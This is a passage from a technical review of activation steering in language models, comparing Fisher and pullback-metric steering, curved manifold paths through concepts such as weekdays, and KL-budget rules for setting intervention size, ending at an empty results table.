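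The fixed proportions also complicate a test of whether the Jacobian matters. Wang and colleagues ran FishBack with the output Fisher H in place of G, which ignores the layers in between. The off-target KL was 1.35 to 2.72 times as high as with G on GPT-2 and 1.41 to 3.56 times as high on Qwen, while Llama had too few usable cases to tell. In the larger models, though, H usually turned the concept gradient only slightly, and the fixed proportions enlarged that correction about fivefold. The fairest comparison is at GPT-2's layer 11, where k is about 1.1 for H. G still did better there in 97% of cases, by a median factor of 2.6, which is good evidence that steering needs the Jacobian even near the output.

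### Predicting the gain in advance

Picozzi uses the damped least-disturbance step without fixed proportions and asks whether G can predict how much it will help. For a direction u, the output cost per squared unit of gain is

uᵀGu / (qᵀu)²

Dividing this quantity for the concept gradient by its value for the damped Fisher direction gives the expected advantage of the Fisher direction. In the two-coordinate example with damping of 10, the ratio is 12.6/0.83, or about 15. An experimenter can calculate it before steering because it depends only on G, q and the damping.

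Picozzi tested the prediction on 11 models from six families, with three objectives, three depths and 12 prompts per objective. For each combination, Picozzi scaled the Fisher and Euclidean steps to produce the same actual change in the objective and measured the KL, repeating this for three sizes of change. Of 3,564 planned measurements, 3,515 were usable. The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967 (95% interval 0.957–0.975), though the prediction was less accurate for larger steps.

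This result mostly confirms that the quadratic formula holds for small steps, as earlier tests had already shown. It also provides a way to tell which prompts and layers would benefit enough to justify computing G, and shows that the benefit can be substantial. The average advantage was 11.8-fold a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1-fold halfway and 6.6-fold at three quarters. FishBack's advantage also declined in later layers, but here a sizeable gain remained. That fits the idea that FishBack's fixed proportions caused part of its loss there, although Picozzi's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

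Picozzi's ratios are much larger than the 1.30 to 2.45 that Wang and colleagues found relative to the Euclidean version. The two studies differ in their models, objectives, measures of side effects and the size of the change. In the FishBack tests, a concept probability had to rise from 0.3 to 0.9, a change of 3.0 in log-odds, while Picozzi's measurements were designed to test a prediction for small steps.

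### Longer paths and reusable updates

Picozzi took the repeated steps of at most 0.02 nats described earlier, in both the Fisher and the Euclidean directions, to go further than one small step allows. The test covered 216 prompts and 16 models, two of them instruction-tuned. Both methods reached all four targets on every prompt. For each combination of model, objective and target, the Fisher paths accumulated on average 11 to 127 times less KL than the Euclidean paths.

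These results show that the advantage persists beyond one step, but the total changes were modest. The largest target was a change of 0.4 in the log-odds, which would raise a probability of 50% to only 60%. The accumulated KL is the sum of the KL over successive steps, not the KL between the first and last predictions.

Recalculating the step for each prompt would be impractical in many applications, so Picozzi also looked for a single update to use on many prompts. Picozzi averaged the concept gradient over four donor prompts and the metric G over four reference prompts on which predictions should stay the same, then added the same resulting update to the activations of eight new prompts. The tests covered two objectives, preferring true statements and resisting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

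The update moved the average score on the new prompts in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength, although the smallest change was only 0.013 in log-odds. When matched with the Euclidean update for change on the donor prompts, it altered predictions along the reference texts 2.9 to 6.3 times less. Averaging the metric over the donor prompts instead of the reference prompts at least doubled the change in those predictions, so the choice of prompts for G matters as well as the choice of metric.

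This experiment is closer to ordinary steering than the others, and its gains are smaller. Even these gains may be larger than they would be on unrelated text, because Picozzi measured the change on continuations of the same four reference prompts that defined the metric. Picozzi also matched the methods on their donor effects rather than their effects on the new prompts, so if the Fisher update transferred less well than the Euclidean one, part of its lower KL would reflect a weaker intervention.

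### Truthfulness, sycophancy and style

Picozzi also steered two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. The objective was the difference in log-probability between two prewritten continuations, such as an honest answer and a flattering one. Picozzi computed a separate direction for each of 12 prompts and compared the methods at the same average change in the objective.

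| Objective | Reduction in off-target KL compared with the Euclidean gradient |
|---|---|
| Honest over flattering answers | 8- to 74-fold |
| True over false statements about capital cities | 30- to 190-fold |
| Positive writing style | 4- to 550-fold |

Contrastive Activation Addition often failed to reach the required change, so the table compares the Fisher step only with the raw gradient. The raw gradient may be a weak baseline, because in the FishBack experiments on Qwen3-8B, Contrastive Activation Addition had a lower median ratio than the Euclidean version, although the two medians come from different sets of cases.

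The same method can steer toward several objectives at once by replacing q with a weighted sum of their gradients. When steering sycophancy and style together, changing the weights shifted the balance between them, while adding the two Contrastive Activation Addition vectors moved sycophancy in the wrong direction.

Picozzi also gave the models a 20-item multiple-choice test to see whether steering harmed their abilities. The test showed no difference between the Fisher and Euclidean methods, even though their off-target KL on Qwen2 differed by a factor of 36 to 50. Picozzi points out that each item is worth five percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small effect. But it is the only check in this experiment that doesn't use KL, and it provides no evidence that the method with much lower KL preserved the models' abilities better.

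### From one token to whole responses

In their main steering experiments, Wang et al. and Picozzi measured success by the probabilities of chosen tokens or prewritten answers. They measured side effects by KL divergence, which the Fisher step minimises by design. A model that prefers a prewritten honest answer also may not write an honest answer itself.

Both sets of experiments support the basic claim that the pullback metric finds directions with less effect on the next-token prediction. No one seems to have independently replicated the 8-billion-parameter results yet, and none of these experiments used a model near the current frontier. Entesari and colleagues tested a Fisher penalty on whole responses, but only at the last hidden state.

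Other geometric methods have had some success but don't fill this gap. The method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) improved the main measures of helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity in all four models tested, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Helpfulness win rates rose by 1.9 to 9.7 percentage points. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns its metric with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. The version trained on the model's outputs was the most reliable at reaching a target class, but as the number of classes grew, the learned geometry agreed less with the model's behaviour along the path to the target. The pullback metric avoids this problem because it is computed from the model's own derivatives and needs no training.

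*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects in the text that steered models wrote. The researchers steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with ordinary difference-of-means vectors, at strengths that kept the text from degenerating. Another language model scored the responses for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points. Roughly 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which responses became either more elaborate or more terse. This kind of change develops over a whole response, so a KL measured at one token could easily miss it.

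Some effects also changed sign depending on which of two behaviours was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. Small Fisher steps at one activation can't produce such a reversal, because the effect of steering concept i on the score for concept j has the sign of q_jᵀG⁻¹q_i, which stays the same when i and j are swapped. Difference-of-means vectors don't have this symmetry, so the reversals could come from the vectors or from the way effects build up over many tokens. Ong and colleagues did not use Fisher steps, so we can't tell which from their data.

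Even for one token, the step with the least total KL can change a particular behaviour more than the Euclidean step does. Suppose a second score in the two-coordinate example depends only on the second coordinate, as the log-odds of a rare word might. The Fisher step changes that score by 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the Euclidean step, even though the Fisher step's total KL is 25.5 times smaller.

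## Curved steering paths and the range of natural activations

The least-disturbance step is reliable only near the activation at which one computes G. Steering further, for example from a prediction of Monday to a prediction of Thursday, means choosing a whole path π(t) through activation space. A metric that varies from place to place gives each path a length:

L(π) = ∫ √(π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t)) dt

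The length of a path is the sum of the norms of its small steps, each measured with the metric G at that point. A geodesic is the shortest path between two activations. Geodesics are straight lines if G is the same everywhere, but if G varies, a curved path can be shorter than a straight one.

Suppose a model represents the seven weekdays as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. The straight line from Monday to Thursday has a Euclidean length of 1.95, shorter than the 2.69 of the arc through Tuesday and Wednesday. But the midpoint of the line is only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The nearest days are 0.81 from this midpoint and the farthest is 1.22 from it, so the activation there doesn't clearly represent any day. If the model never produces such activations, its later layers haven't been trained to handle them.

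### Three metrics on the same activations

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of steering, each as a geodesic under a different metric.

| Metric | Matrix at activation h | Geodesics |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | I | Straight lines |
| Density | I / (αρ(h) + β) | Bend towards common activations |
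| Output pullback | J_pᵀMJ_p + εI | Change the output as little as possible along the way |

In the density metric, ρ(h) measures how common activations like h are, and α and β are positive constants. The matrix is a multiple of the identity, so it scales lengths equally in every direction, by a factor that depends only on location. In the weekday example, let ρ be 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, with α + β = 1. Lengths off the circle are then multiplied by 1/√β. With β = 0.1, the straight line has a length of 6.2, which is much longer than the arc. With β above 0.52, the straight line is shorter than the arc. Whether the path bends therefore depends on constants that the experimenter chooses.

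In the output metric, J_p describes how the predicted probabilities respond to the activation, and M is a metric on predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues use the Hellinger distance, (1/√2)‖√p − √p′‖. For small changes its square is one eighth of the squared Fisher norm, so the output metric is the familiar pullback metric up to a constant. But they group all tokens other than the days into a single outcome, "other", so moving probability among those tokens adds no distance.

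The shortest Hellinger path from a confident prediction of Monday to a confident prediction of Thursday passes through a midpoint where each has a probability of 0.5, and it skips Tuesday. The metric ignores what tokens mean, so Monday is as far from Tuesday as it is from Thursday. To get a path through the days in order, Wurgaft and colleagues allow only predictions on a curve fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. Their output path therefore also depends on what the model normally produces, in this case predictions rather than activations.

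### Steering through the week

The main experiments ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with similar tasks for months, letters and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues fit the curve of natural activations in three stages:

1. Record the activation at the last token of each prompt at layer 28, and keep the 64 directions in which these activations vary most.
2. Average the activations of all prompts that have the same correct answer, which gives one point per day.
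3. Draw a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the points, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

They fit a second curve in much the same way to the square roots of the model's average predictions. Distances along the two curves have a correlation of 0.89 for months and at least 0.99 for the other tasks. Straight-line distances between activations correlate less strongly with distances along the prediction curve, at 0.36 to 0.89.

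They then moved the activation from one day's average to another's through 50 points, either in a straight line or along the curve. At each point they measured the Bhattacharyya distance, −log Σ_a √(p_a q_a), between the prediction p and the nearest point q on the prediction curve, then summed these distances.

For the output metric, they chose a path along the prediction curve and searched for activations that would produce it. An R² of 1 would mean that the path through these activations lies exactly on the activation curve.

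| Task | Total distance from natural predictions, straight path | Same, curved path | R² with activation curve, straight path | Same, output-derived path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* compares curved and straight steering paths through the days of the week. The curved path moved probability from each day to the next, while the straight path jumped between distant days and also made the model predict tokens that aren't days. Curved steering also worked in two dimensions. After the model had learned an artificial 5 × 5 grid of words from its prompt, moving along one axis of a fitted surface changed the row but not the column.

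The output-derived paths are clearly closer to the activation curve than straight lines are, although the match for ages is weak. This is good evidence that the two kinds of geometry are related on these tasks, but how much the curve improves steering is less clear. A prediction split evenly between two days is 0.35 from one that gives either day full probability, while the average point on a straight weekday path is only about 0.02 from the prediction curve, so the straight path must leave that curve only slightly or briefly. Both paths also join the same two averages, so the choice between them matters mainly when steering stops partway.

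Straight steering replaced the whole 4,096-dimensional activation, while curved steering replaced only its components in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the curved path's advantage could therefore come from keeping the rest of the activation rather than from the path's shape.

Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar match in a small video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. Output-derived paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. But in this experiment they defined the "output" by the activation's distance from points on the activation curve, so some agreement was guaranteed by the definition. When they used the unrestricted Hellinger geodesic as the target, the recovered path left the activation curve.

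### Learning the output metric

The spline needs a correct answer for each prompt, and someone has to decide in advance whether the concept forms a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* removes both requirements by training an encoder φ, a small network that maps each activation to a short vector. The training makes the distance between two such vectors match the Hellinger distance between the model's predictions on the two prompts:

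‖φ(h₁) − φ(h₂)‖ ≈ d_H(p₁, p₂)

The learned metric is J_φᵀJ_φ + εI, where J_φ is the encoder's Jacobian. To find a geodesic, the method starts with points on a straight line and moves all but the two endpoints until the path is as short as possible under this metric. It needs a list of the relevant tokens, such as the seven days of the week, but no labels for individual prompts.

Straight-line steering is the special case in which the metric is the identity. Spline steering is the case in which only paths along the spline s(u) are allowed, with the metric s′(u)ᵀs′(u). The second case is rather trivial because the analyst already chose the route by drawing the spline. An open curve has only one path between two points, and a loop has only two.

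The tests used the same four tasks and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | Method | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural predictions | Straight line, 64 directions | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| | Spline, 64 directions | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| | Learned metric, all directions | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
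| Probability of the target at the end | Straight line or spline | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| | Learned metric | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| In-between answers visited | Spline | 37% | 82% | 59% | 95% |
| | Learned metric | 63% | 50% | 28% | 14% |

The first two rows are the closest to a replication of the spline result, and the spline's advantage almost disappears in them. With both methods limited to the same 64 directions, the spline did slightly better on letters and slightly worse on months and ages. This supports the suspicion that the original gain came partly from how much of the activation each method replaced. It isn't decisive, because neither method steered the model well here, and an intervention that barely changes the prediction can look natural for that reason alone.

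The learned metric was the most reliable at reaching the target, but it lost its advantage in naturalness on the tasks with more possible answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* leaves open whether better training would fix this.

The learned metric's path may have steered more strongly only because it replaced all 4,096 dimensions, while the other methods worked in 64 directions. When the encoders worked in the same 64 directions, all 22 completed tests gave nearly the same results as a straight line. The experiments didn't include the obvious control, a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions. The learned paths also passed through few of the in-between letters and ages, as a nearly straight path might.

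The researchers also computed the exact output metric for weekdays by differentiating through the layers above the intervention. Paths found with the exact metric scored the same as the learned ones, and the points on them differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the two ends. The exact calculation took about three minutes per pair of days, and the encoder took 30 seconds. This suggests the encoder is a good substitute on the smallest task. But if both searches stayed close to the straight line they started from, the paths would have agreed under almost any metric.

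### Curves fitted to activations alone

Other methods curve the steering path without using the model's output. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses kernel principal component analysis to map activations to a space where some curved patterns become straight. The method shifts the activation in a straight line in that space, maps it back, and restores whatever the mapping lost from the original activation.

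The tests covered two models with at most 4 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions about four behaviours, such as power-seeking, the curved method produced a larger maximum shift than linear steering in seven of eight comparisons. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for linear steering. On written responses scored for humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, the curved method scored higher than linear steering in three comparisons, lower in four and the same in one. For rudeness in the Llama model, it scored 26, compared with 86 for linear steering.

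These results show that a curved path can have a stronger effect, but not that it has fewer side effects, because Raval and colleagues compared each method's largest effect instead of comparing the methods at equal effect.

Their evidence for curvature is also weaker than it looks. They trained autoencoders on the activations and divided the length of the geodesic, measured in activation space, by the straight-line distance between the compressed codes. If a decoder tripled every distance, flat data would give a ratio of 3, so a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show that the activations lie on a curved surface.

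In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) apply the idea to personas, which are less neatly structured than weekdays. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions. Their metric is roughly the inverse covariance of nearby personas, so the same step counts as shorter in directions where personas often differ than in directions where they rarely do. Unlike the density metric of Wurgaft and colleagues, it depends on direction as well as location.

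Xu and colleagues tested whether distance predicts behaviour by measuring how often a persona that behaves similarly is closer than one that behaves differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, Euclidean distance ranked the two correctly 62.1% of the time and geodesic distance 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using a single inverse covariance everywhere gave 64.3%, and following curved paths with Euclidean steps gave 65.8%, so weighting directions differently and following curved paths each seem to help a little.

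Steering along these paths also produced more coherent intermediate personas, mainly where the path was furthest from a straight line. One measure of coherence was how similar a persona's responses were to one another, which repetition would also raise. Xu and colleagues use the curve only to set the direction of the vector they add, and they set its length by interpolating between the Euclidean lengths at the two ends.

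*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does something similar for image generators. Its method learns a curve γ for a concept and an encoder that finds an activation's position z on the curve. To move the activation by α along the curve, it adds γ(z + α) − γ(z) to the activation. If γ is a straight line, this difference is the same vector for every activation, as in ordinary steering.

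### Directions with zero output cost

The output metric assigns zero length to any move that leaves the next-token prediction unchanged. The weekday task has eight outcomes (seven days and "other") whose probabilities sum to 1, so at most seven independent directions can affect them to first order. The other directions, at least 4,089 of the 4,096, are free. Without the εI term, a path could go any distance along the free directions without adding to its length, as long as they remained free. With ε = 0.001, a step of Euclidean length 1 along one of them adds 0.03 to the path's length. The εI term is again a form of damping, so which path is shortest depends partly on the choice of coordinates.

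With the full vocabulary, fewer directions have no effect at all on the output, but most still have very little, as Wang and colleagues found. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured the pullback metric in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median effective number of dimensions was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of the total, and the sensitive directions changed with the context.

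Wurgaft and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for activations that would produce a chosen path of predictions. They limited the search to 32 directions, and on three of the four tasks they also penalised activations whose length differed from that of the averages at the two ends. The penalty discouraged what they call a high-norm shortcut, an unusually large activation that produces the right output. So the output didn't fully determine the path, and some of the match with natural activations came from these restrictions.

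A move that doesn't affect the next token can still affect later ones, because the model consults earlier activations as it continues. Shafran and Geva account for this by adding up the metric over later positions:

G_total = Σ_t J_tᵀ(diag(p_t) − p_tp_tᵀ)J_t

Here p_t is the prediction t tokens later, and J_t describes how its logits respond to the original activation. A step that leaves the current prediction unchanged but causes a KL of 0.1 nats at each of the next nine positions counts as zero under the usual metric and 0.9 nats under this one. The formula holds the intervening text fixed, so it still omits the effect of the model generating a different word and continuing from there.

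Shafran and Geva also trained linear probes using only the directions to which the output is sensitive. This improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lowered concept-detection accuracy by only 3%. An ordinary probe can include other directions because they help detect a concept, even though moving along them does little to produce it.

A density metric has the opposite weakness, because it discourages strange activations but not large changes in behaviour. If a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes complies, both activations are natural. A path between them has the same length under the metric as a path between two ways of saying hello, provided the two paths have the same Euclidean length and pass through equally common activations.

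### Combining the two

The metrics can be combined by adding a density penalty to the output length. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* tried this by training a network to generate whole paths that were short under the learned metric and stayed close to common activations. In preliminary runs, the paths curved far from the straight line but did not follow the learned metric. The researchers attributed this to a weak constraint towards natural activations and left the method out of their main results.

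Mabrok proposes a stricter combination for the last hidden state: allow only natural activations and measure distances among them with the Fisher metric. If Φ maps a few coordinates to the surface of natural activations, and J_Φ is its Jacobian, the metric in those coordinates is J_ΦᵀHJ_Φ. Steering then can't leave the surface, even in directions that don't change the prediction, and moves along the surface count as longer if they change the prediction more. At an earlier layer, G would replace H. Mabrok didn't test this for steering, and it would require a good map of the surface, which is much harder to get for refusal or honesty than for weekdays. This method would also rule out any behaviour missing from the data used to fit the surface.

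On a surface with two or more dimensions, the Fisher metric could identify the natural path that changes the output least. A single curve like the weekday spline already fixes the route, so the metric can only determine the size of each step along it.

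## Setting the size of an intervention

Most steering adds one fixed vector, so the only choice left is its size, which experimenters usually set by trial and error. If the Fisher norm makes steering more predictable, one budget in nats should work across prompts, layers and models, where a single tuned coefficient does not.

### Coefficients, lengths and angles

Let v be a steering vector scaled to length 1, and let h be the activation it is added to. To set the coefficient α in h + αv, the experimenter tries several values and keeps one that changes the behaviour without ruining the text. A variant makes α a fixed fraction of the length of h. Rotation methods instead turn h towards v without changing its length. *Spherical Steering* (2026) uses rotation and also varies the strength with the model's uncertainty about the input. It reports gains of 10% over addition on three multiple-choice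 benchmarks.

Suppose two activations are perpendicular to v, one of length 10 and one of length 40. The cosine between each activation and v measures how far that activation has turned towards the concept.

| Rule | Activation of length 10 | Activation of length 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5v | cosine 0.45, new length 11.2 | cosine 0.12, new length 40.3 |
| Add v times half the length | cosine 0.45, new length 11.2 | cosine 0.45, new length 44.7 |
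| Rotate to a cosine of 0.45 | cosine 0.45, new length 10 | cosine 0.45, new length 40 |

Adding a steering vector with a fixed coefficient turns a short activation much further than a long one. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) therefore argue in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* that experimenters should set the activation's angle and length separately. They tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering for truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxicity three quarters of the way through each network. Linear probes detected these concepts almost as well from activations rescaled to length 1 as from the originals, while probes that used only the length did little better than chance.

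Length still affected the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva compared rotation with a version of addition that adds enough of v to each token's activation to reach the same cosine. If an activation starts perpendicular to v, reaching a cosine of 0.7 by addition makes it 40% longer and leaves its other components unchanged. Rotation keeps the length the same and shrinks those other components to 71%. At high cosines, rotation raised perplexity far more than addition did and lost more general knowledge. Making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at a cosine of 0.7, while task scores changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points. This was the largest increase they tried, and it always gave the lowest perplexity at that cosine, so the best length may be greater still.

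In another of their comparisons, every token received the same coefficient, and restoring the original length afterwards made little difference to the results. Both comparisons change only the length, and it is unclear why length matters so much more in the earlier one.

An angle is also a Euclidean quantity. It removes the effect of the activation's overall scale, but two 20-degree rotations can still change the predictions by very different amounts if the model is more sensitive to one direction than the other.

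### How unstable one coefficient is

Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering strength had to be tuned within narrow margins and the effect of one vector varied between inputs, sometimes reversing. Variation in activation length can explain only part of this. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths within a layer varied a lot in Gemma but were fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, apart from the first token of the prompt. But lengths grow with depth, so a coefficient chosen for one layer can be badly wrong at another.

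Changing the size of an intervention cannot fix every failure. Wang and colleagues tuned the step size separately for every method in their verb experiments, then counted how often each method reached its target concept probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, Contrastive Activation Addition reached 67% of the targets at layer 3 and all of them at layer 9, while Activation Addition reached 13% at layer 3 and 97% at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B, Contrastive Activation Addition reached 56% at layer 8 and 87% at layer 24. Because the step sizes were already tuned, most of these misses probably reflect a poor direction. A better rule for choosing α would not fix those misses or an effect with the wrong sign.

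### A coefficient from a KL budget

The Fisher alternative starts from the predicted cost of adding αv, which is ½α²vᵀGv. Setting this equal to a budget of ε nats gives

α = √(2ε / vᵀGv)

The quantity vᵀGv is the squared Fisher norm of one unit of v, and it can vary between prompts. Suppose it is 0.04 on prompt A and 0.0004 on prompt B, and the budget is 0.02 nats.

| Rule | Coefficient on A | Predicted KL on A (nats) | Coefficient on B | Predicted KL on B (nats) |
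|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient tuned on A | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Coefficient tuned on B | 10 | 2 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Budget for each prompt | 1 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Budget for the average of both | 1.4 | 0.04 | 1.4 | 0.0004 |

A coefficient tuned on the insensitive prompt overshoots the budget a hundredfold on the sensitive one. Computing α separately for each prompt avoids this. Averaging vᵀGv over reference prompts gives a single reusable coefficient, but it meets the budget only on average. With n reference prompts, the effect on the most sensitive one can be up to n times the budget.

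The Fisher rule equalises the change in output, but not necessarily the intended effect. The concept score changes by αqᵀv, where q is the concept gradient. If the score responds to v a tenth as strongly on prompt B as on prompt A, the tenfold larger coefficient on B produces the same effect on both prompts. But if the score responds equally on both, the rule makes the effects differ tenfold, whereas a single coefficient would have made them equal. Whether the rule makes steering more predictable therefore depends on whether the concept score's sensitivity to v rises and falls with the output's. This has to be tested separately from the accuracy of the KL predictions.

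### How accurate the predicted KL is

The formula is accurate for small steps. If its errors are no larger than those in Picozzi's 99 test cases, a coefficient chosen to produce 0.01 nats would produce between 0.0095 and 0.0122 nats.

The formula's prediction of the Fisher step's advantage over the Euclidean step becomes less accurate as steps grow. Picozzi tested it at relative sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10, where the measured advantage was 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755 of the predicted one, averaged over models. This fraction fell at each increase in size in all 11 models, which the overall median doesn't show. The advantage is a ratio of two quantities, one for each step, so these figures don't show the error in either quantity. If the formula underestimated both by the same factor, the predicted ratio would still be correct.

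In another experiment, Picozzi made changes whose size came from the model itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. Using one for the middle of Pythia-410M, Picozzi set one active feature at a time to zero and compared the predicted and measured KL over 303 such ablations.

The rank correlation was 0.997 for the Fisher prediction and 0.896 for the strength of the feature's activation, which is close to a Euclidean measure of size. The difference of 0.101 has a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.136. This is strong evidence that the formula can rank changes of realistic size by their effect on the output. Setting a coefficient also requires predictions of the right magnitude, which rank correlation doesn't measure. It would be just as high if every prediction were too small by a factor of three. The result for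 activation strength also shows that Euclidean size ranks these ablations fairly well.

### Where the formula fails

A token with probability 0.01 is a useful test case. Changing its logit by x, which can be positive or negative, gives an exact KL of log(0.99 + 0.01eˣ) − 0.01x.

| Change in the logit | Predicted KL (nats) | Actual KL if raised | Actual KL if lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000050 | 0.000051 | 0.000048 |
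| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0070 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.145 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.040 |

Raising a token's logit by 5 takes its probability from 1% to 60%, and the resulting KL divergence is seven times what the Fisher formula predicts. Lowering the logit by 5 from the same starting point produces a third of the predicted divergence. The formula predicts the same divergence for v and −v, although they often represent opposite behaviours.

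The error is worst when steering towards a response that is currently unlikely, which is the usual aim. Setting the coefficient from a budget can make the error worse, because the output Fisher information is small when the model is confident, and this makes the coefficient large. If one token has probability 0.999 and the only other token has 0.001, a budget of 0.02 nats allows an increase of 6.3 in the second token's logit. That raises its probability to 36%, and the actual KL divergence is 0.44 nats, 22 times the budget.

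Picozzi derives the next term in the expansion. For a small multiple t of a given step, it adds

(t³/6)(T + 3aᵀCb)

where a and b are the first and second derivatives of the logits along the step, C is diag(p) − ppᵀ, and T is the third central moment of the logit changes a under the current prediction. T describes the lopsidedness in the table, and the other part comes from the curvature of the layers above the intervention. In the example, the layers have no curvature and T is 0.0097. For an increase of 1, the correction raises the prediction from 0.0050 to 0.0066 nats, close to the true 0.0070. For an increase of 5, it gives only 0.33 nats against a true 0.86, so another term does not rescue the formula at that size.

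Both parts matter inside a real network. Accounting for the curvature of the layers cut the average error in the cubic term from 0.345 to 0.018 in a small test on Pythia-410M with four prompts and three layers.

Wang and colleagues ask how far one can safely go. Let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions in use, and suppose the error in the formula is at most K‖δ‖³. The quadratic cost is at least ½m‖δ‖², so the error stays below a fraction η of it whenever

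‖δ‖ ≤ ηm / (2K)

The intervention must also stay within the region where K is valid. The bound is very cautious because it allows for the least sensitive direction. When the direction v is already fixed, vᵀGv can replace m, and the permitted length grows in proportion. The experimenter still needs K, which is harder to estimate than G.

A test in a small synthetic model shows that a step can have a good direction even when it is far too long for the predicted KL to be reliable. The steps exceeded the reliable radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183, depending on the model's size, but the Fisher direction still had a median cosine of at least 0.997 with the exact direction of least KL. So good results from large steps along Fisher directions are not evidence that the formula sets the step size correctly.

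### Activation plateaus

A different kind of failure occurs when the output barely changes until the intervention crosses a threshold. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that moved the activation after the first layer from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output stayed nearly constant for part of the way and then changed sharply, usually at a single boundary. Networks with random weights had no such stable regions, and the boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training.

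Other work measures how wide these plateaus are. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations towards random ones and recorded the step at which the activation at layer 11 had shifted by a Euclidean distance of 20. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotated activations at constant length and recorded the smallest angle at which the downstream response exceeded a threshold. That angle depended on the direction of rotation, so rotations by the same angle can have different effects.

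A metric measured in the middle of a plateau doesn't show where the plateau ends. Suppose the KL is 0.0001α² up to α = 8 and then jumps to 1 nat. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the formula gives α = 10, past the edge, where the KL is 100 times the budget. Picozzi's 99 cases wouldn't reveal this problem because they used only small steps.

Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers separate the intervention from the measurement. The Fisher formula may therefore be least reliable for setting size in early layers, even though the Fisher direction had its largest measured advantage there. But these studies measured distances between activations or outputs and did not compare the thresholds with G. Researchers could check how often a coefficient set from a KL budget exceeds a threshold.

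### A KL bound for shortening reasoning

In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) used a KL budget to set the strength of an ordinary steering vector. They wanted to shorten the long chains of intermediate steps that reasoning models write, which often include repeated checks and changes of approach. They averaged the difference in final activations over 50 pairs of long and short solutions to the same problems, then added a multiple of this average at every token the model generated.

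They replaced the quadratic approximation with an upper limit. If steering changes the logits by a vector Δ, the exact KL is

KL = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ΔᵀC(t)Δ dt

where C(t) is the softmax covariance, diag(p) − ppᵀ, after a fraction t of the change. No eigenvalue of C(t) can exceed ½, and 1 − t integrates to ½, so the KL is at most ¼‖Δ‖². If the layers in between are nearly linear, Δ is α times a fixed vector of length a, and a budget of ε permits

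α = 2√ε / a

A further correction shrinks α when the layers are strongly curved.

Unlike the Fisher formula, the limit on KL holds for logit changes of any size, but it is very loose because it counts every token's logit equally, however improbable the token. In the three-token model, the third token has probability 0.01. If KL must stay within 0.001 nats, the limit allows that token's logit to rise by 0.06, while the Fisher formula allows 0.45. If the logit rises by 5, the limit is 6.25 nats, but the actual KL is 0.86.

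Azizi and colleagues used a budget of 0.001 nats for all three of their models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Benchmark | Average length before (tokens) | Average length after (tokens) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
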